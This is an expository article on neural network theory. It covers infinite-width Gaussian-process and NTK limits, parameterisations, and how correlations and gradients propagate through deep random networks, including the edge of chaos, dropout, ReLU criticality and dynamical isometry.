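# The neural tangent kernel in wide and deep networks, and how signals and kernels change with depth

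## Wide random networks and kernels

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that measures how far a training step on one moves a neural network's output on the other. In a network with very wide layers, the NTK hardly changes during training, so the course of training has an exact formula, which it ordinarily lacks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the NTK in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, building on two decades of work on wide, untrained networks with random weights. Huang and Deng (2026) organise their review of the field, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, around three pillars, one of which is infinite-width limits of this kind.

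### Networks and how they learn

A fully connected network maps an input $x$, a list of $n_0$ numbers, to an output through $L$ layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds its own constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation. It then applies a fixed non-linear activation function $\phi$ and passes the result on. Without $\phi$, the network would be a single linear map. Two common choices are ReLU, $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at $-1$ and $1$.

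Write $z_i^l(x)$ for the pre-activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, $W$ for the weights and $b$ for the biases. Then

$$z_i^{1}(x)=b_i^{1}+\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}W_{ij}^{1}\,x_j,\qquad z_i^{l+1}(x)=b_i^{l+1}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}^{l+1}\,\phi\big(z_j^{l}(x)\big).$$

The last layer applies no activation function, so the output is $f(x)=z^L(x)$, here a single number. The depth is $L$. The layers before the last are the hidden layers, so a network with one hidden layer has $L=2$. Each hidden layer has $n$ neurons, and $n$ is called the width.

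Before training, the weights and biases are independent Gaussian random variables with mean zero. The biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$ and the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, or $\sigma_w^2/n_0$ in the first layer.

Training adjusts all these parameters, written together as $\theta$, to fit $N$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with known labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$. A loss function measures the misfit, and the theory mostly uses the squared loss

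$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2.$$

Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and takes a small step downhill, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where the step size $\eta$ is called the learning rate. Theorists often shrink the steps to zero and rescale time to match, which gives a smooth path called gradient flow, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. This equation generally has no closed-form solution because $f_\theta$ depends on the parameters in a complicated way.

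### Kernels and kernel regression

A kernel is a function $K(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. It must be symmetric, and the table of its values on any set of inputs must have no negative eigenvalues, which is the same condition that a table of covariances satisfies. Kernel regression predicts by a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_iK(x,x_i)$, and chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ so that the prediction at each training point equals its label. In matrix form, with $X$ for the training inputs and $y$ for their labels,

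$$f(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y.$$

Two training points are enough to see it work. Let each have similarity 1 to itself, let their similarity to each other be 0.5, and let the labels be $y_1=3$ and $y_2=0$. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1\\ \alpha_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second weight is negative, even though the second label is zero, because it must cancel the first point's contribution to the prediction at the second point: $4\times0.5-2\times1=0$. A new input with similarity 0.8 to the first point and 0.6 to the second gets the prediction $4\times0.8-2\times0.6=2$. An input with similarity 0 to both points gets the prediction 0.

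If the similarity between the training points rises to 0.99, the weights become about 151 and $-149$, and a tiny error in the similarities ruins the prediction. A kernel under which all inputs are nearly identical is almost useless for telling labels apart, and great depth can make a network's kernel like this.

The similarity function is fixed in advance, and the labels affect only the $\alpha_i$. Neural networks, by contrast, are usually described as learning their own notion of similarity from the data.

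### Why a wide random layer is Gaussian

Kernels enter the theory of neural networks through the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small independent random terms has a nearly Gaussian distribution. In a random network with one hidden layer, the hidden neurons have independent weights, so for a fixed input $x$ their activations $\phi(z_j^1(x))$ are independent draws from one distribution. The output is a bias plus $n$ terms $W_{j}\,\phi(z_j^1(x))$, each with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi^2]/n$. Dividing by $n$ keeps the total variance of these terms at $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi^2]$ for any width, and their sum becomes Gaussian as $n$ grows.

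By the same argument, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. This one has mean zero, so its kernel, the covariance between the outputs at each pair of inputs, specifies it completely.

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, found this result in the mid-1990s. He was interested in Bayesian methods and wanted to know what a random choice of weights implies about the function a network computes. *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022), a talk that restates the argument, also points out a drawback. Each weight into the output shrinks to zero as the width grows, so no single hidden neuron matters in the limit. The Gaussian limit depends on the weights having finite variance. If the output weights come instead from a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, with its scale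 shrinking like $1/n$, the limit is not Gaussian and some individual neurons keep a sizeable effect. Neal suggested that such networks could still pick out "hidden features" from data. But nobody has a feasible way to compute directly with this non-Gaussian limit, while the Gaussian one needs only matrix algebra.

Neal proved that a limiting Gaussian process exists but did not give its kernel. In *Computing with infinite networks* (1997), Christopher Williams derived explicit formulas for the kernels of two activation functions, including the error function, whose graph is close to that of tanh.

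### Deep networks

For deeper networks the obvious plan is to repeat the argument layer by layer, and it gives the right answer. Write $\Sigma^l(x,x')$ for the covariance between the pre-activations of a layer-$l$ neuron on the inputs $x$ and $x'$. Then

$$\Sigma^{1}(x,x')=\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{n_0}+\sigma_b^2,\qquad \Sigma^{l+1}(x,x')=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\phi(v)\big]+\sigma_b^2,$$

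where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian with mean zero, variances $\Sigma^l(x,x)$ and $\Sigma^l(x',x')$, and covariance $\Sigma^l(x,x')$. The kernel at the output, $\Sigma=\Sigma^L$, is the neural network Gaussian process kernel, or NNGP kernel.

ReLU makes the expectation easy. If $\theta$ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between $u$ and $v$,

$$\Sigma^{l+1}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{\Sigma^l(x,x)\,\Sigma^l(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

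In a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$, two perpendicular inputs of squared length $n_0$ each have variance 2 in the first layer, and their covariance is 0. In the second layer the variances are still 2, but the covariance is $2/\pi\approx0.64$. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so even unrelated inputs come out somewhat alike.

This plan has a gap at finite width, because the second-layer neurons all take input from the same first-layer neurons. They are uncorrelated but neither independent nor exactly Gaussian, so the plain central limit theorem does not apply to the third layer. Two papers for the same 2018 conference address this. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) sends the widths to infinity one layer at a time, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*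 (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) lets all the widths grow together, which is closer to practice. The extended version of its proof allows even very unequal growth, such as $n$, $n^2$ and $n^3$ in successive layers. It relies on a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, those whose joint distribution stays the same under reordering. The activation function must be continuous and satisfy $|\phi(u)|\le c+m|u|$ for some constants $c$ and $m$, as ReLU and tanh do.

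These results do not establish how wide a network must be to be close to the limit. Williams expected an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. In his small simulations with one input, a finite network generally needed hundreds of hidden neurons to match the Gaussian process, although ten were sometimes enough. Matthews and colleagues compared 2,000 random ReLU networks with 2,000 draws from the limiting process and found that, at equal width, deeper networks were further from the limit.

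Proofs of the rate are much more recent. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, collect the known bounds. They measure the gap by pairing random networks with draws from the Gaussian process as closely as possible and taking the root-mean-square difference. On a fixed set of inputs, at any depth, this gap is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$. For one hidden layer and polynomial activations, they show that the constant grows no faster than the square root of the number of inputs, so the bound is informative only when the width grows at least as fast as the number of inputs. Measuring the error per input removes that growth. They use this to prove, in the same setting, that the largest gap over a whole bounded region also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

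The same limit also emerges from non-Gaussian weights, as was first proved in 2023. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies how fast it emerges. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) extends convergence rates to other architectures, including recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every time step.

### Predicting without training the network

A Bayesian starts from a prior distribution over functions and conditions it on the data. If the prior is the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network, conditioning on $f(X)=y$ leaves another Gaussian, with mean and variance

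$$\Sigma(x,X)\,\Sigma(X,X)^{-1}y,\qquad \Sigma(x,x)-\Sigma(x,X)\,\Sigma(X,X)^{-1}\Sigma(X,x).$$

The mean is kernel regression with $K=\Sigma$, and the variance provides an error bar with almost no extra computation. The main computation is inverting one $N\times N$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $N^3$. Williams remarked that computing with an infinite network may be easier than with a finite one. When Matthews and colleagues compared the two on a dataset of 100 points, sampling from a finite Bayesian network took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds. Their finite networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons. The two methods agreed closely on five of six small datasets, and the finite network predicted better on the sixth.

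In 2017, Lee and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with fully connected networks, training both on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their best ReLU Gaussian process classified 55.7% of test images correctly, against 53.1% for the best ReLU network trained by gradient descent. Both figures are low because neither model used information about which pixels are neighbours. The comparison shows that a fixed kernel could rival a fully connected network, but it did not include the image models that people used in practice.

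It is tempting to read the formula as a description of a trained wide network. It does describe one, but only a network in which the last layer alone has learned. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, froze every layer except the last after the random draw. The output is then linear in the parameters that still move, and gradient flow on the squared loss can be solved. Averaged over random draws, the prediction after time $t$ is

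$$\Sigma(x,X)\,\Sigma(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Sigma(X,X)\,t}\big)\,y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. As $t$ grows the exponential dies away and the Bayesian mean remains. The spread across random draws also converges to the Bayesian variance. In effect, then, the hidden layers contribute a large stock of random features and the data decide only how to combine them.

When every layer is trained, each contributes to the change in the output, and the NTK governs training instead of $\Sigma$. Lee and colleagues showed that the resulting predictions still form a Gaussian process in the infinite-width limit, but in general this process is not the Bayesian posterior of any model.

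### Two ways to write the same weights

Even the result about the last layer depends on the parameterisation. In the standard parameterisation, the trained parameters are the weights $W$ themselves, drawn with variance $\sigma_w^2/n$. In the NTK parameterisation, the trained parameters are $\omega$ and $\beta$, drawn with variance 1, and the weights and biases are $W_{ij}=\sigma_w\,\omega_{ij}/\sqrt n$ and $b_i=\sigma_b\,\beta_i$. Both parameterisations give the same distribution over functions at initialisation, and hence the same $\Sigma$.

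By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\omega$ is $\sigma_w/\sqrt n$ times the gradient with respect to $W$, and a change in $\omega$ moves $W$ only $\sigma_w/\sqrt n$ times as far. A step on $\omega$ with learning rate $\eta$ is therefore equivalent to a step on $W$ with learning rate $\eta\sigma_w^2/n$. For biases, the learning rate is multiplied by $\sigma_b^2$, which doesn't depend on $n$. Jacot and colleagues used $\sigma_w=1$, $\sigma_b=0.1$ and a learning rate of 1.0, and noted that this behaves like an ordinary network of width 100 with a learning rate of 0.01.

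The last layer shows why theorists bother. To first order, a gradient step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$ in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients:

| | Standard | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | $W$, $b$ | $\omega$, $\beta$ |
| Variance at the start | $\sigma_w^2/n$, $\sigma_b^2$ | 1, 1 |
| Inner product of last-layer gradients | $\sum_j\phi(z_j)\phi(z_j')+1$ | $\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\sum_j\phi(z_j)\phi(z_j')+\sigma_b^2$ |
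| As $n\to\infty$ | grows in proportion to $n$ | tends to $\Sigma(x,x')$ |

Here $z_j$ and $z_j'$ are the last hidden layer's pre-activations on the two inputs. In the standard column, the effect of a training step grows with the width, so the learning rate has to shrink like $1/n$ to keep training stable. The bias term still has the wrong weight relative to the rest after this correction. Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020) observed in *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* that training the last layer then no longer reproduces the Bayesian kernel.

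They also objected that the NTK form removes any influence of the layers' relative widths in the limit, although those widths affect how real networks train, and that it changes the balance between weights and biases. They instead wrote the width as $n=sN_0$, where $N_0$ is the width of the actual network, and sent only $s$ to infinity. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the kernels from the two forms were about equally accurate. For a finite network, choosing between the forms is equivalent to choosing learning rates, and Lee and colleagues gave layer-by-layer rates that make training identical in both.

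By early 2018, theorists understood random networks well, but not trained ones. The Gaussian limit requires the weights to be independent, and they stop being independent after the first step of gradient descent, because each weight then depends on the same data and on all the other weights. Each weight in a wide layer needs to change only slightly, but together these changes must turn a random function into one that fits the labels. Theorists had begun to study this process in networks with one hidden layer. According to Jacot and colleagues, how gradient descent changes the function computed by a deep network was still an open problem.

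## How similarity between inputs changes with depth in a random network, 2016–2019

For most choices of $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$, the recursion for $\Sigma^l$ converges to the same value for every pair of distinct inputs as the number of layers grows. It is then almost impossible to tell from the output of a very deep random network which inputs were similar. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) explained why in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* by splitting the recursion into two maps, one for the size of each input and one for the correlation between two inputs.

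### The length map

Write $q^l$ for $\Sigma^l(x,x)$, the variance of a pre-activation in layer $l$. In a wide layer this is also the squared length of the vector of pre-activations, divided by $n$. Setting $x'=x$ in the recursion gives the length map

$$q^{l+1}=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^l}\,z)^2\big]+\sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. A value $q^*$ that the map leaves unchanged is a fixed point.

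For tanh without biases, the map multiplies a small $q$ by about $\sigma_w^2$, because $\tanh(z)\approx z$ near zero. If $\sigma_w<1$, $q$ shrinks to zero for every input. If $\sigma_w>1$, small values of $q$ grow, but tanh levels off and limits large ones, so all nonzero inputs converge to the same positive fixed point $q^*$. Any nonzero bias variance also gives a single positive $q^*$, because the biases add variance at each layer.

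Poole and colleagues tested these predictions in tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. Single random networks followed the predicted curves closely, and lengths often settled within about four layers. After that, all inputs have the same length and can be distinguished only by the angles between them.

### The correlation map and χ₁

The correlation between two inputs at layer $l$ is $c^l=\Sigma^l(x,x')/\sqrt{\Sigma^l(x,x)\,\Sigma^l(x',x')}$. Since lengths settle so quickly, set both of them to $q^*$. The recursion then becomes $c^{l+1}=\mathcal{C}(c^l)$, with the correlation map

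$$\mathcal{C}(c)=\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)]+\sigma_b^2}{q^*},\qquad u=\sqrt{q^*}\,z_1,\quad v=\sqrt{q^*}\,\big(c\,z_1+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,z_2\big),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. This choice of $u$ and $v$ gives each variance $q^*$ and makes their correlation $c$.

At $c=1$ the two variables coincide. The numerator is then the length map at $q^*$, which equals $q^*$, so $\mathcal{C}(1)=1$ for every activation function and every choice of variances. This had to be so, since identical inputs stay identical. What matters is whether nearly identical inputs move together or apart, and that depends on the slope of the map at 1. When the covariance of two Gaussian variables rises, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ rises at the rate $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$. Therefore

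$$\mathcal{C}'(c)=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)],\qquad \chi_1=\mathcal{C}'(1)=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big].$$

When the correlation $c^l$ is close to 1, $1-c^{l+1}\approx\chi_1(1-c^l)$. The squared distance between two vectors of equal length is proportional to $1-c$, so $\chi_1$ is also the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared size of a small perturbation.

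### Order, chaos and the edge between them

As $\sigma_w$ increases from zero with $\sigma_b$ fixed and positive, the network starts in the ordered phase, where $\chi_1<1$ and any two inputs converge as they pass through the layers. The biases dominate in this phase, and because they are the same for every input, they make all inputs look alike.

As $\sigma_w$ grows, $\chi_1$ rises above 1 and the fixed point at $c=1$ becomes unstable. In this chaotic phase, nearby inputs separate with depth, and a new stable fixed point $c^*<1$ appears where the biases' tendency to make inputs more similar balances the weights' tendency to make them less similar. As $\sigma_w$ increases further, $c^*$ falls towards 0. Inputs remain distinct in the chaotic phase, but their original similarity is lost, as it is in the ordered phase. A pair that starts at correlation 0.99 and a pair that starts at 0.1 both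 end at $c^*$.

The edge of chaos, where $\chi_1=1$, separates the two phases. For tanh it is a curve in the $(\sigma_w,\sigma_b)$ plane that starts at $\sigma_w=1$, $\sigma_b=0$ and passes near $\sigma_w^2=2$, $\sigma_b^2=0.104$.

In the simulations, correlations took about 20 layers to settle, while lengths took four, because the correlation map lies closer to the diagonal $\mathcal{C}(c)=c$, which makes each step smaller. Poole and colleagues also passed a circle of inputs through random tanh networks. In the ordered phase the circle contracted, and in the chaotic phase it became a tangled curve whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth. They were studying expressive power, and proved that no shallow network can compute these random functions efficiently. They called the chaos transient because a network, unlike most chaotic systems, stops after a fixed number of steps.

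However, gradient descent cannot necessarily adjust a tangled function. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) asked how deep a network can be before it becomes untrainable.

### Depth scales

Near a fixed point, the correlation map is almost a straight line. Put $c^l=c^*+\epsilon^l$ and keep only the first-order term. Then $\epsilon^{l+1}=\mathcal{C}'(c^*)\,\epsilon^l$, so the deviation shrinks by the same factor in every layer:

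$$|c^l-c^*|\sim e^{-l/\xi_c},\qquad \xi_c=-\frac{1}{\log\mathcal{C}'(c^*)}.$$

The depth scale $\xi_c$ is the number of layers over which the gap between the correlation and its fixed point $c^*$ shrinks by a factor of $e\approx2.7$. In the ordered phase, $c^*=1$ and $\xi_c=-1/\log\chi_1$. A network with $\chi_1=0.9$ has a depth scale of about 9.5 layers, and one with $\chi_1=0.99$ about 100. At the edge of chaos, $\log\chi_1=0$ and the depth scale is infinite. In the chaotic phase it is finite, because the slope of the correlation map at the new fixed point is below 1.

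The same step for lengths gives the factor $\chi_1+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(h)\,\phi''(h)]$, where $h$ is a Gaussian pre-activation with the settled variance $q^*$. For tanh, the second term is negative because $\phi$ and $\phi''$ have opposite signs, so the factor stays well below 1 even where $\chi_1=1$. Lengths therefore settle quickly on both sides of the edge, and replacing them with $q^*$ in the correlation map introduces little error.

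Schoenholz and colleagues iterated the exact maps from $q=0.8$ and $c=0.6$ for many pairs of variances and fitted exponentials to the results. The fits agreed well with both formulas. Because the maps and the formulas both assume infinite width, this comparison tests the straight-line approximation rather than real networks.

Because of this convergence, the NNGP kernel $\Sigma(x,x')$ tends to $q^*c^*$ for every pair of distinct inputs. In the ordered phase, all entries of the kernel matrix become equal, so tiny errors in the similarities ruin a prediction. The NTK also degenerates with depth, but differently in each phase.

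### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient of the loss, starts at the output and works backwards. Let $\delta_i^l=\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial z_i^l$ be the sensitivity of the loss to one pre-activation. By the chain rule,

$$\delta_i^l=\phi'(z_i^l)\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ji}^{l+1}\,\delta_j^{l+1}.$$

Now square both sides and average over the random weights. If the weights in this formula are independent of everything else in it, the cross terms average to zero, and each of the $n$ remaining terms carries a factor $\sigma_w^2/n$. The result is

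$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^l)^2\big]=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z^l)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^{l+1})^2\big]=\chi_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^{l+1})^2\big].$$

The factor $\chi_1$ therefore determines how both perturbations in the forward pass and gradients in the backward pass grow or shrink. Over 100 layers, $\chi_1=0.9$ multiplies the mean squared gradient by about 0.00003, while $\chi_1=1.1$ multiplies it by about 14,000. In the ordered phase, later layers shrink the effect that changing an early weight has on the output to almost nothing, so the early layers barely learn. In the chaotic phase, later layers amplify that effect, and a step small enough for the early layers is far too small for the late ones.

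The independence assumption is the weak point, because the same matrix $W^{l+1}$ produced $z^{l+1}$ in the forward pass, and $\delta^{l+1}$ depends on $z^{l+1}$. Schoenholz and colleagues adopted the assumption as an approximation, then measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, using MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude at about the predicted rates. There were deviations near the edge, which they attributed mainly to finite width.

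Greg Yang's *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) proves that the assumption gives the correct result in wide fully connected networks, and *Tensor Programs III* (2020) gives another proof. Reusing the weights adds a term proportional to the average diagonal entry of the weight matrix, which goes to zero as the width grows. The result matters beyond the study of initialisation because, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) points out, Jacot and colleagues implicitly relied on the same assumption when they computed the NTK.

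### Which networks trained

Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can train only if it preserves information about the inputs on the forward pass and about the gradients on the backward pass. Both conditions hold when the depth $L$ is not much larger than $\xi_c$. To test this, they trained fully connected tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with depths from 10 to 300, $\sigma_w^2$ from 1 to 4 and $\sigma_b^2=0.05$. They used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and RMSProp, which also adapts the step size for each parameter.

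Networks trained successfully at depths up to about $6\xi_c$, where about 1/400 of the initial deviation from $c^*$ remains. This limit is about 57 layers for $\chi_1=0.9$ and nearly 600 for $\chi_1=0.99$. It followed the theoretical curve on both datasets and with both optimisers, even though the formula for $\xi_c$ does not involve the data. The theory does not predict the factor of 6, and Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for it.

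Huang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks*, repeated the experiment and found that the limit of $6\xi_c$ was too low. Without dropout, the best-fitting limit was 12 times $1/|\log\chi_1|$, the depth scale of the gradients. In the ordered phase this scale equals $\xi_c$, so the new limit is twice the old one. In the chaotic phase it is shorter than $\xi_c$, and exploding gradients stop training before the loss of correlation does. In one comparison they also trained for 1,000 steps instead of 300, so the multiple probably depends on training time, which makes it less reliable than the shape of the boundary.

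These experiments measured whether a network could fit its training data. The networks that Schoenholz and colleagues trained successfully reached about 98% test accuracy on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10, close to what Lee and colleagues later got from fully connected networks and Gaussian processes. The experiments are not evidence that a 300-layer network of this kind is better than a shallow one.

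### Why dropout removes the critical point

Dropout is a training technique that switches off neurons at random, to keep a network from relying too much on any of them. Let each neuron stay on with probability $\rho$, and divide the surviving activations by $\rho$ to keep their average unchanged. The random switching adds variance, so the length map becomes

$$\bar q^{\,l+1}=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{\bar q^{\,l}}\,z)^2\big]+\sigma_b^2.$$

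The covariance between two inputs has no factor $1/\rho$, because the network draws separate random masks for them and the noise averages out. Suppose now that two inputs arrive at some layer with correlation 1 and the settled length $\bar q^*$. At the next layer their correlation is

$$1-\frac{1-\rho}{\rho\,\bar q^*}\,\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{\bar q^*}\,z)^2\big],$$

which is below 1 for any $\rho<1$. Even two copies of the same image drift apart. Correlation 1 is no longer a fixed point, so there is no value of $\sigma_w$ at which it changes from stable to unstable, and $\xi_c$ is finite everywhere. In the MNIST experiments, dropping just 1% of the neurons limited trainable depth to about 100 layers.

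Dropout also helped separate the effects of unstable gradients and decaying correlations on training. For a single input, it acts like an increase of the weight variance to $\sigma_w^2/\rho$, so a suitable $\sigma_w$ still keeps gradients stable while correlations between inputs decay. Schoenholz and colleagues found that $\xi_c$ predicted the trainable region in this case. Huang and colleagues found that both scales matter and that the shorter one limits training. They also found that the independence assumption failed in their simulated dropout networks. The assumption predicts that the correlation between the gradients of two inputs decays on the scale $\xi_c$, but the decay followed $\chi_1$.

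### ReLU

The analysis so far assumes that lengths converge to a single $q^*$, which is not always true for ReLU. ReLU sets the negative half of a Gaussian to zero, which halves its mean square, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi(\sqrt q\,z)^2]=q/2$ and the length map is linear, $q^{l+1}=\tfrac12\sigma_w^2q^l+\sigma_b^2$. Lengths grow without limit if $\sigma_w^2>2$ and converge if $\sigma_w^2<2$, where the network is in the ordered phase. At $\sigma_w^2=2$, any bias adds $\sigma_b^2$ to the squared length in every layer. Only $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b=0$ give both $\chi_1=1$ and bounded lengths, so the edge of chaos shrinks from a curve to a point. At that point, every input keeps the length it had in the first layer.

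Practitioners already used this point. Kaiming He and colleagues had recommended it in 2015 because it keeps the variance constant from layer to layer, but they did not study correlations. Putting $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b=0$ into the ReLU formula for $\Sigma^{l+1}$ and dividing by the common variance gives

$$\mathcal{C}(c)=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)}{\pi}.$$

Two inputs that are orthogonal in the first layer have correlation $1/\pi\approx0.318$ in the second. Applying the map repeatedly gives 0.494, 0.605, 0.681 and 0.736. The correlation is 0.87 after ten steps and about 0.996 after 100, so even the best ReLU initialisation eventually makes all inputs alike.

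Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, showed that with dropout, $\sigma_w^2=2\rho$ keeps lengths stable and the correlation map becomes $\rho\,\mathcal{C}(c)$. If half the neurons drop out, the correlation between inputs converges to about 0.22, with a depth scale of only about 0.8 layers. Noise added to the activations acts like an extra bias. Lengths still settle if $\sigma_w^2<2$, but at $\sigma_w^2=2$ they grow in every layer, so a ReLU network with additive noise has no critical initialisation.

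### How slowly correlations approach 1 at the edge

Correlations can still change with depth when the depth scale is infinite. The linear approximation no longer shrinks the deviation, so the next term in the expansion determines how it changes. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) derived the resulting rates in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*.

For ReLU the slope of the map is $\mathcal{C}'(c)=(\pi-\arccos c)/\pi$, which equals 1 at $c=1$. Expanding one term further gives

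$$\mathcal{C}(c)\approx c+s\,(1-c)^{3/2},\qquad s=\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}\approx0.30.$$

Write $\gamma_l=1-c^l$, so that $\gamma_{l+1}\approx\gamma_l-s\gamma_l^{3/2}$. The trick is to follow $\gamma_l^{-1/2}$ instead, because it grows by nearly the same amount, $s/2$, in each layer. After many layers $\gamma_l^{-1/2}\approx sl/2$, and hence

$$1-c^l\approx\frac{4}{s^2l^2}=\frac{9\pi^2}{2\,l^2}.$$

For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the correction is proportional to $(1-c)^2$ instead. On the edge of chaos the map near 1 is

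$$\mathcal{C}(c)\approx c+\frac{(1-c)^2}{\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{2}{\sigma_w^2\,q^*\,\mathbb{E}[\phi''(h)^2]},$$

where $h$ is again a Gaussian pre-activation with variance $q^*$. Now $1/\gamma_l$ grows by about $1/\beta$ per layer, so $1-c^l\approx\beta/l$.

ReLU is faster because it has a kink at zero, which smooth functions lack. Two inputs at a small angle activate slightly different sets of neurons, and the share of neurons active for only one of them is proportional to the angle, which is of order $\sqrt{1-c}$ and so much larger than $1-c$. For example, starting from orthogonal inputs, a critical ReLU network reduces $1-c$ to 0.1 in about 13 layers, while a tanh network with $\beta=50$ needs roughly 500.

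Along the tanh edge, $\beta$ grows without limit as $\sigma_b$ approaches zero, but $q^*$ also shrinks, so the signal fades. As a compromise, Hayou and colleagues suggested choosing $\sigma_b$ so that $\beta\approx L$. In a search over $\sigma_b$ on MNIST, the best values were 0.080 for 30 layers and 0.020 for 200 layers, compared with 0.071 and 0.022 from their rule.

They also trained networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, initialising each network either on the edge or in the ordered phase at $\sigma_w=\sigma_b=1$. ELU in the table replaces the flat half of ReLU with the curve $e^x-1$.

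| MNIST test accuracy, 200 layers (2019) | Edge of chaos | Ordered phase |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.6% | 10.1% |
| tanh | 97.2% | 10.0% |
| ELU | 97.6% | 10.1% |

With ten digits, random guessing achieves 10%. The gap between activation functions was wider on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 36.6% with ReLU and 44.1% with tanh. Both figures are below the 55% of Schoenholz and colleagues, so the extra depth lowered accuracy, and a good initialisation only partly made up for it.

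*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) reports that even on the edge, tanh networks with large weight and bias variances learn poorly within about 100 epochs. Their pre-activations are so large that most neurons are on the flat parts of tanh, where $\phi'$ is close to zero.

### Dynamical isometry

Some of this variation among critical networks arises because $\chi_1$ is an average over directions. Even when it equals 1, a layer can stretch some perturbations and shrink others. For example, suppose the weight matrix of a ReLU layer is a scaled orthogonal matrix with $\sigma_w^2=2$, which preserves angles and multiplies all lengths by the same factor. ReLU then switches off half the neurons. A small perturbation doubles its squared length if it ends up entirely in the surviving neurons and disappears if it ends up entirely in the others. The mean factor over all directions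 is exactly 1.

In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) computed how this spread builds up with depth. They studied the input-output Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the last layer with respect to the input. $J$ is the product, over all layers, of each layer's weight matrix and a diagonal matrix of its slopes $\phi'$. The singular values of $J$ are the factors by which the network stretches small perturbations along different directions, and the mean of their squares is $\chi_1^L$. A network has dynamical isometry if all the singular values are close to 1, not only their mean square.

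Their formulas are simplest for activation functions whose slope is either 0 or 1, namely ReLU and "hard tanh", which is a straight line between $-1$ and $1$ and flat outside. Let $p$ be the fraction of neurons with slope 1. At $\chi_1=1$ and large depth, the squared singular values have:

| | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | $L/p$ | $L(1-p)/p$ |
| Largest value, approximately | $eL/p$ | $eL(1-p)/p$ |

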